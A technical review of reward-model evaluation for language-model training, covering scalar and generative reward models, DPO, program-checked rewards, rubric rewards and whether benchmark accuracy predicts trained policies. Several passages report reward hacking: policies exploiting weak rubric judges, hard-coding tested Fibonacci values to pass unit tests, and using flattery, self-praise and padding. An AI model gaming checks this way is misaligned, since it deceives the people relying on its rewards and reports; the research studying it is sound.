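A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the highest average. Wu and colleagues call their hybrid's accuracy the best to date, but their comparison includes only the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, not the stronger Llama version. The generative models came within about five points of the top scalar model, in most cases with roughly a thousandth of the preference data. The table doesn't establish which design is better, because the models also differ in base model, size and data.

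A fairer test uses the same base model and the same pairs. Song and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and averaged their scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The scalar model scored 71.6 per cent, IRPM 77.1 and a pairwise generative model 77.7. Written reasoning therefore added about six points when there was little training data. Part of the reason is that Qwen3 could already reason. When simply prompted for a critique and a score, with no preference training, the same base model averaged 72.9 per cent, more than the scalar model trained from it. A generative model can use its existing knowledge to partly work out what a scalar model has to learn from training pairs, which would also explain why scalar models need so much more data.

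Model size also affects the comparison. In Chen and colleagues' results, a scalar model led at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but RM-R1 gained more from being larger. On their three benchmarks, RM-R1 averaged 73.9 per cent with 7 billion parameters, and the first-generation Skywork scalar model averaged 77.5 with 8 billion. RM-R1 rose to 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion, while the best scalar model they tested scored 78.8 with 70 billion. Some older scalar models hardly gained from size. InternLM2's reward model, for example, averaged 73.9 with 7 billion parameters and 73.6 with 20 billion.

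That may have been due more to poor data than to the scalar design. Trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs, the Qwen3 scalar models improved with each increase in size, from 70.9 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 with 8 billion, although each increase added less. Liu and colleagues expected larger models to do better still, but stopped at 8 billion because of the cost of training and running them. None of these studies trained a large scalar model and a large generative one on the same millions of carefully filtered pairs, so it is unclear whether large generative models would still have an advantage with better data.

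The designs also differ in the consistency of their rankings, another intrinsic measure besides accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different people's preferences, compared the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, with much larger general-purpose models instructed to score or rank answers. The scalar model matched the best of them on accuracy, at about 70 per cent of pairs, but its rankings were far more consistent, at 58 per cent against 16. The larger models had no special training as judges, so the result is weaker evidence about RM-R1 or IRPM. But it shows that size alone doesn't make a generative judge's rankings stable, and unstable rankings add noise to every reward calculated from them.

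## The view that learned reward models should be replaced or narrowed

Scalar and generative designs both leave RLHF dependent on a general reward model that has to judge any answer to any prompt. Some researchers would rather replace this model or narrow what it judges. DPO trains the language model without a separate reward model. Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a program wherever a program can check the answer. Rubrics break one overall judgement into a list of narrower ones.

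### Training on preferences directly

DPO starts from the standard RLHF objective, with its KL penalty. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model does. Training should then maximise

average of r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over the policy's own answers. Lambert works through the derivation in full, but the main steps are short. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

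average of log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The values of the denominator don't add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, fixes this and changes the objective only by a constant. The average is then the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed distribution, which is zero only when the two are identical. So the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

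Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can also run backwards, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is the best one:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO can therefore use β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as an answer's score and train the policy with the same loss used to train a scalar reward model.

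Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model writes only two answers, equally often, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The best policy then writes the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. We can recover the difference between the scores from these probabilities, since 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) is about 1.

Lambert warns that people often misread DPO as avoiding reward models. DPO removes only the separate reward model and the sampling and scoring of new answers during training. The choice of preference data and the final evaluation still matter as much. Lambert and Calandra note that merging the reward model with the policy makes it harder to study either alone.

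The merger also creates a problem, because the loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap widens by 2, but the policy writes the chosen answer only about a third as often. The lost probability goes to answers that are neither among the chosen nor the rejected answers in the data, and Lambert says the practical effect of this shift is not well understood.

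Another limit is that a fixed set of preference pairs can't adapt as the policy's behaviour changes, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Some variants of DPO therefore sample new answers during training and collect new preferences between them. One of these, D2PO, uses a reward model to label the new pairs, which brings back the model that DPO had removed.

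Even so, DPO takes little compute and is easy to run. Lambert recommends that most developers start with it, although it tends to do slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. He thinks the data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

With DPO, an intrinsic metric can't save a policy training run, because the reward model isn't finished until the policy is. A developer can still measure the ranking accuracy of the policy's implied scores on held-out pairs, but accuracy doesn't show which answers gained the probability that others lost. A test that takes little compute would be more useful for choosing the preference data, including any model that labels it. In most popular DPO datasets, a strong language model picked the winners, so its biases, such as one toward long answers, pass into the policy. Two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained using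 a simpler scheme, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The scheme relies on the larger model's answers usually being better.

### Rewards from a program

For some tasks, a developer can write down what counts as success. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the policy's response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another, the policy writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program runs it on three inputs (0, 1 and 10) and checks the outputs against the known values. A program can also check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as to start with a verb. Many different responses would satisfy that instruction, and the program can check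 each one without a reference answer.

Training then proceeds as in RLHF, with the program in place of the reward model. Lambert writes that developers may train on the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, and that many have dropped the KL penalty because these rewards are harder to over-optimise than learned ones. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

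These rewards are still proxies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. A policy would get the full reward for reaching 77 through two mistakes that cancelled out, or for writing a Fibonacci function that stored the three tested values and returned wrong values for every other input.

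Ranking accuracy on preference pairs hardly applies to a program like this, but developers do run a low-compute test with the policy before training. They sample perhaps 16 answers to each question from the starting policy and, in many recipes, keep only the questions it gets right between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. If p is the share of correct answers, the reward variance on that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails and between 0.16 and 0.25 for the questions kept. This is the same measure that Razin and colleagues use, but here it selects questions rather than reward models.

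### Credit for partial success

Lambert reports that when a program passes, say, two of its three tests, some developers give it partial credit while others give it nothing. The theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* predicts that partial credit can leave a policy stuck on mediocre answers.

The paper tests this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. To build each dataset, the team took prompts from UltraFeedback and added the same two instructions to every prompt. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The team trained the model with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

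When the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work.

Suppose the policy follows the easy instruction in 60 per cent of its answers and the hard one in 2 per cent, independently, so it follows both in 1.2 per cent. About 82 per cent of 16-answer groups then contain no complete success, and the all-or-nothing reward gives the policy nothing to learn from them. Partial credit gives answers different rewards in almost every group, but mostly according to whether they follow the easy instruction.

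So neither partial credit nor an all-or-nothing reward is safe in general. In some of the paper's further experiments, the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit despite a large initial difference between them, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Even when a program can check each instruction, the better reward depends on the policy, as it does with learned reward models.

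### Rubrics

Rubrics extend checking to questions that no program can mark. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train policies on medical and scientific questions. They wanted an alternative to preference-trained reward models, which need many comparisons and tend to reward surface features such as length.

They had a strong language model write a separate rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The criteria had to make sense on their own, so that a judge with no expert knowledge could apply them. The writer labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and

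reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A reward from an answer checker is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric, slightly paraphrased, to two invented answers. Answer A correctly calculates 780 milliequivalents and recommends giving the full amount. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the danger but shows no calculation.

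| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the blood values call for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
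| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **0.32** | **0.49** |

The safe answer, B, scores higher under the rubric, but the dangerous answer, A, still gets a third of the full reward. The fourth criterion has two parts, and answer A meets only the first. A careless judge that gave answer A credit for the whole criterion would raise its reward to 0.45, almost as high as answer B's.

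Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, though it is harder to see where a rating comes from. They tested policies on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

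| Source of the judge's rating in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Much of the benefit came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge scored only 0.3 points below using a rubric written without it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference comparison. The finer details of the rubric mattered less. In another experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. A generic rubric for all questions did worse than one written for each question.

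The main comparison found relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over a judge with no rubric. A further weakness is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the training rewards and marked the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also have scored well. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was at most 7 per cent, but it is safer evidence because that multiple-choice science test has fixed answers.

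Rubrics can also be used alongside answer checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used checkers for closed problems and rubrics for open ones, which worked better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### How policies exploit rubrics

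The worry about GPT-4o-mini was justified. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of both.

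Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. They counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected:

| Judge in training | Subject | Credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
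| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, that score was still improving at the end of training.

A judge's overall error rate does not predict this well. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only 10 per cent of the medical criteria before training, yet 39 per cent of the first new credits were wrong, because training favours whatever the judge passes, including its mistakes. The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: passing a criterion when the answer met only part of it, as in the bicarbonate example; crediting something the answer only implied; and accepting a related point instead of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake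 in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Using a stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models judging overall quality without it preferred the policy from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual accuracy, concision and relevance got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happens because the rubrics mainly reward the presence of particular content, which encourages long answers with many claims. Their evidence for this is only correlational.

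*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how a policy can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" on every question by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content. Its remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so no fixed template earns the reward reliably. This should help against tricks aimed at a few criteria, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric never had. Policies also exploit more general weaknesses in judges, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways they do so.

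Rubrics make intrinsic testing more informative because a developer can compare the judge with people or stronger models on each criterion and see what kinds of mistakes it makes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the judge with higher agreement also produced the better policy, but they trained policies with only two judges.

They also propose a test that needs no judge. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the test measures how much less likely the policy would be to give those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each of four training runs, the measure correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel of strong judges. It can't replace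 testing the reward before training, because measuring it requires a training run.

### The case for keeping learned reward models

The main reply is that much of what people want from a language model has no checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that verifiable rewards are useful only where a verifiable truth exists. Lambert contrasts a request to sum primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear, complete and helpful. Models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still go through a great deal of RLHF, and Amazon's recipe for Rufus-Air ended with a scalar reward model.

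Rubrics can assess some of these qualities, but only by relying on a model's judgement again. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five mysterious artefacts. A program could probably count the artefacts, but another criterion requires language that "stimulates curiosity and critical thinking", and a judge assessing that does much the same job as a general reward model. A rubric makes the judge's mistakes easier to find because it narrows each question, but people still have to check the answers.

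Developers can also train a model to write its own rubrics, which makes it a learned reward model in the full sense. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters. It lists the differences between two answers, identifies those that matter, turns them into a rubric, marks both answers and picks the better one.

The team first fine-tuned the model on example judgements, then continued with reinforcement learning under different rewards. They tested each version on preference pairs where human annotators had agreed, checking both the verdicts and the reasons:

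| Version | Correct verdicts (%) | Key reasons found (%) | Right verdict for the wrong reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Rewarded for the verdict alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model slightly more accurate but much worse at finding the differences that had decided the preference. Ranking accuracy would have shown only the small improvement. The figures for reasons are less certain than those for verdicts because another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference reasons, so a sound reason it missed would have counted as wrong.

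## Does accuracy on a benchmark predict the trained policy?

Ranking accuracy barely reflected the change in RIGHTDIFF's reasoning, but it might still predict how good the trained policy will be. To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, train a policy with each, and check whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. They usually report the match as a correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). A Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, while a Spearman correlation uses only their order.

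In one early test, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models of middling accuracy produced the best policies. The team used PPO to train T5 models, a family of small language models from 2019, to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models had trained for anywhere from 2 to 5,730 steps and were 44 to 77 per cent accurate. But the team graded the policies with three other reward models that were only 70 to 78 per cent accurate, hardly better than the best ones under test. Some policies may have looked worse because the graders were wrong.

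### Reward models with known errors

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues avoided unreliable graders by simulating the ground truth. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each model. They treated one model's scores as the truth and the other nine models' scores as approximations of it. Repeating this with each of the ten gave 90 combinations. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model from April 2024.

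For each combination, accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the copy ranked in the same order as the truth. The team also compared a policy optimised with the copy to one optimised with the truth itself:

share of the gain kept = (G(copy) − G(start)) / (G(truth) − G(start))

G is the average ground truth score of a policy's answers. If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy optimised with the truth scores 3.0, and the policy optimised with the copy scores 2.5, then optimising with the copy achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain.

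The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain kept was 0.75 under best-of-N sampling (N = 1,280) and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive relationship and stress that reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

A developer mostly wants to know which reward model to pick, so the team also checked where the most accurate copy's policy ranked among the nine. The average of 1/rank was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. If that policy always ranked second, the average would be 0.5, and picking a copy at random would average 0.31.

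Accuracy would be a better guide if reward models made only random errors. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true score plus noise, and that both follow bell curves. Wen and colleagues derive how accuracy should then relate to the share of a rise in score that is a real improvement. Their equations reduce to

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

About a tenth of the rise is real at 60 per cent accuracy, half at 75 per cent, and about nine-tenths at 90 per cent. The best-of-N results included clear exceptions to this curve. The true score hardly ever fell as N grew when the reward model with unaltered labels served as the truth, but it eventually fell for nearly every copy, including some of similar accuracy, when the truth was a reward model with 15 per cent of its labels reversed. Noise of this kind shrinks a gain but doesn't turn it into a loss, so some of the errors must have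 been systematic.

The team also tried to make the accuracy test more predictive. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. When the budget for labelling pairwise comparisons was fixed instead, extra answers per prompt still helped to predict best-of-N results, up to a point, but made no significant difference for PPO.

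Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and best-of-N results best when it compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to correctly judge answers that are better than the policy's initial ones.

The PPO figures are not very stable. When the team varied the KL penalty using the same reward models, the run without a penalty gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48, not 0.61. A moderate penalty made accuracy a better guide to the overall order, raising the correlation to 0.67. But it also made accuracy less reliable for picking the best copy, as the average of 1/rank for the most accurate copy fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

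### Reward models judged by human votes

Frick and colleagues used their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to test whether accuracy predicts what people like, which a simulated ground truth can't show. One part of the benchmark has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 leading models of the time, with votes from Chatbot Arena users. The other has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems, with 32 answers to each prompt.

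The policy in their DPO experiment was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from July 2024. It wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models ranked them. The top answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and the rejected answer came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for every reward model.

Training did not improve four of the nine policies, whose ratings on Chatbot Arena were slightly below the untrained model's 1178. The nine ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. The policy with the lowest rating was trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion parameters.

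Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than anything else the team measured, with a correlation of about 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model put the 20 models in the right overall order had almost no correlation with the ratings. Frick and colleagues think accuracy did better because it tests judgements of individual answers, which training also uses. The negative correlation for RewardBench may mean little, because the team had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for that benchmark to explain.

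With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain. The standard method converts the correlation r to a new scale where its error follows a bell curve:

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 1.02

The standard error of z is 1/√(9 − 3), or 0.41, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.22 and 0.95.

The correlation of 0.77 is also the highest of many. For the human votes alone, the team compared seven metrics on seven categories of prompt, which makes 49 correlations. If 49 independent metrics had no real connection with the ratings, the best of them would still reach a correlation of about 0.7 on average in a sample of nine. The actual metrics overlap heavily, so the effect of chance is much smaller here, and accuracy was the obvious metric to choose before anyone saw the results. Still, 0.77 is probably somewhat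 too high.

Much of the result also depends on two reward models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives each reward model's accuracy on the difficult prompts, and these scores correlate at 0.71 with the ratings. Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B were the most accurate and produced the two best policies. Among the other seven reward models, the correlation is only 0.28. Several of the people who made the benchmark also built the Athene models, although voters didn't know which model had written which answer.

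Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did. They put the scores for each category of prompt on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by a low score among its categories instead of the mean. The correlation for accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80, and nearly every other metric improved too. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any weak area during training. This is plausible, but such a small rise means little with nine reward models.

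### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO. Five of the benchmark's six sections use items with four answers, and the sixth, Ties, allows several right answers.

| Section | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often small ones deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an added instruction, such as to avoid the letter u |
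| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but the prompt has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow" |

The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of its six section scores. In the Ties section, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the size of the gaps between scores also counts. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

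The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from November 2024 trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per prompt. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result (95 per cent interval roughly 0.82 to 0.91). Scores on the maths section predicted maths and coding results especially well.

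The team deliberately used a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice among them made little difference, and results on the different tests stopped correlating. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for stronger policies.

Results with PPO were quite different. The team trained the same policy with 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

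| Reward models used for PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, with reversed training labels | 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Two with the policy's lineage but different prompts | 65.8 and 67.1 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

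A very low benchmark score reliably predicted a poor policy. But among the nine matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

Part of this levelling off may come from how Malik and colleagues reported the results. They took the best checkpoint from each policy's training, across a range of settings, so a policy that improved and then got worse would look as good as one that kept its gains. A developer who can't evaluate every checkpoint might see larger differences.

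### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, yet they trained the policy badly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference had a large effect.

The clearest comparison is between three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The one based on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and its policy scored 60.4. The two based on Llama Instruct scored 72.1 and 72.6, but their policies scored only 55.8 and 54.5. The reward model with the highest score was also the best of the 17 for best-of-N sampling, yet PPO with it barely improved on the starting policy. Running PPO again with these reward models and a smaller KL penalty didn't close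 the gap.

A mismatch in prompts lowered scores less. Two reward models were based on Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, a few points below policies trained with matched reward models.

Other benchmarks would not have caught the problem. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The Llama-based reward models scored highly on all of these benchmarks. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

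It is unclear why lineage matters so much. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rate answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push Tulu to answer more like another model, but nobody has tested whether this accounts for the lower scores. The evidence that lineage matters is also limited to one policy and three mismatched reward models.

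### Benchmarks for a particular task

A benchmark may predict better when it tests the same abilities as the policy's final evaluation. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark covering common knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures. They used GRPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models, then gave the policies three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in results, compared with less than 10 per cent for accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench.

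These reward models came from various base models, so accuracy can still be useful when lineages are mixed. But GPT-4o helped write CARB's prompts and graded two of the three final tests, so some of the agreement may reflect which answers GPT-4o rates highly. The third test has fixed answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

*Personalized RewardBench* is less convincing evidence for specialised benchmarks. In each of its 2,830 pairs, both answers are good by general standards, but only one meets the user's needs. The team used six scalar reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy from September 2024, and a larger Qwen model graded the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six reward models would correlate with the PPO results at least that strongly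 about a quarter of the time.

The paper nevertheless calls its benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because it scored 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. But with six reward models, a ranking that put the best one first and the other five in random order would score about 0.94 on average. The benchmark did identify the best reward model, InternLM2-7B, but it ordered the rest no better than chance. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy in both experiments.

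Some of the PPO runs also made the policy much worse. The untrained policy's average score was about 0.14, and two of the six trained policies fell below 0.10. With the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, the score on questions about arts and entertainment dropped from 0.12 to under 0.01. The team had set the KL penalty to zero, so no penalty kept the policy near its starting point. The rankings may therefore partly reflect which reward models happened to avoid a collapse in this fragile set-up.

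### Why the answers differ

The table compares the main tests. All the policies date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the tests don't show whether the correlations hold for much larger or more recent models.

| Test | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Standard of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 |
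| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CARB | 17 | GRPO | Three cultural tests | Above 0.77 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-N | A language model with personal criteria | 0.26 |
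| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | PPO | A language model with personal criteria | 0.37 |

Much of the variation comes from how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model does almost the same job as on a benchmark, because it picks one answer from an existing list. The DPO experiment is closer to this than to PPO, since the reward models only ranked answers that the policy had written before training. In PPO, the policy's answers change during training, and the reward model has to judge the new ones correctly too. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to PPO, where over-optimisation is more of a risk.

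The range of reward models matters just as much. A set that includes some very bad reward models will produce a high correlation even if the benchmark can't distinguish between the good ones. The correlation for Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst one, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark. Among the nine matched reward models that reached the plateau, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small.

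Wen and colleagues found something similar by comparing two extra experiments. In one, they trained reward models on increasingly large portions of the same dataset. In the other, they trained them on the same data but started from Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well in the first experiment, perhaps because those reward models were too alike. Developers usually face this harder problem, because they have already discarded the bad candidates and need to choose among good ones.

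The results also depend on how quality is judged. In the simulated experiment, the reward models shared a base model and most of their training labels, so they probably shared many blind spots, and the copies would look better than they were. Frick and colleagues used real votes, but their best predictor was accuracy on earlier votes from the same website. Voters there may like a certain style, and a reward model that has learned this style would do well on both measures. When the team adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on the checkable problems stayed the same.

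More recent training runs also show that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on RewardBench 2, Preference Proxy Evaluations and HelpSteer3. Each provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its average score across general tasks, science, coding and instruction following collapsed.

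*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models at Nvidia, describes a milder case. RewardBench scores were a reasonable guide to reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't always mean a better result on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat prompts. The team put more weight on how easily a policy could exploit each reward model. With their 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas with a 72-billion-parameter one, its answers stayed about the same length.

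A reward model can also be accurate on a fixed test and give the policy almost nothing to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that did well on fixed test items but had low reward variance: it gave nearly identical rewards to the four answers in every group the team examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and trained the best policy in the comparison. The team concludes that developers should choose a judge by the policy it produces. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team examined just eight groups per judge and evaluated the policies on 100 prompts.

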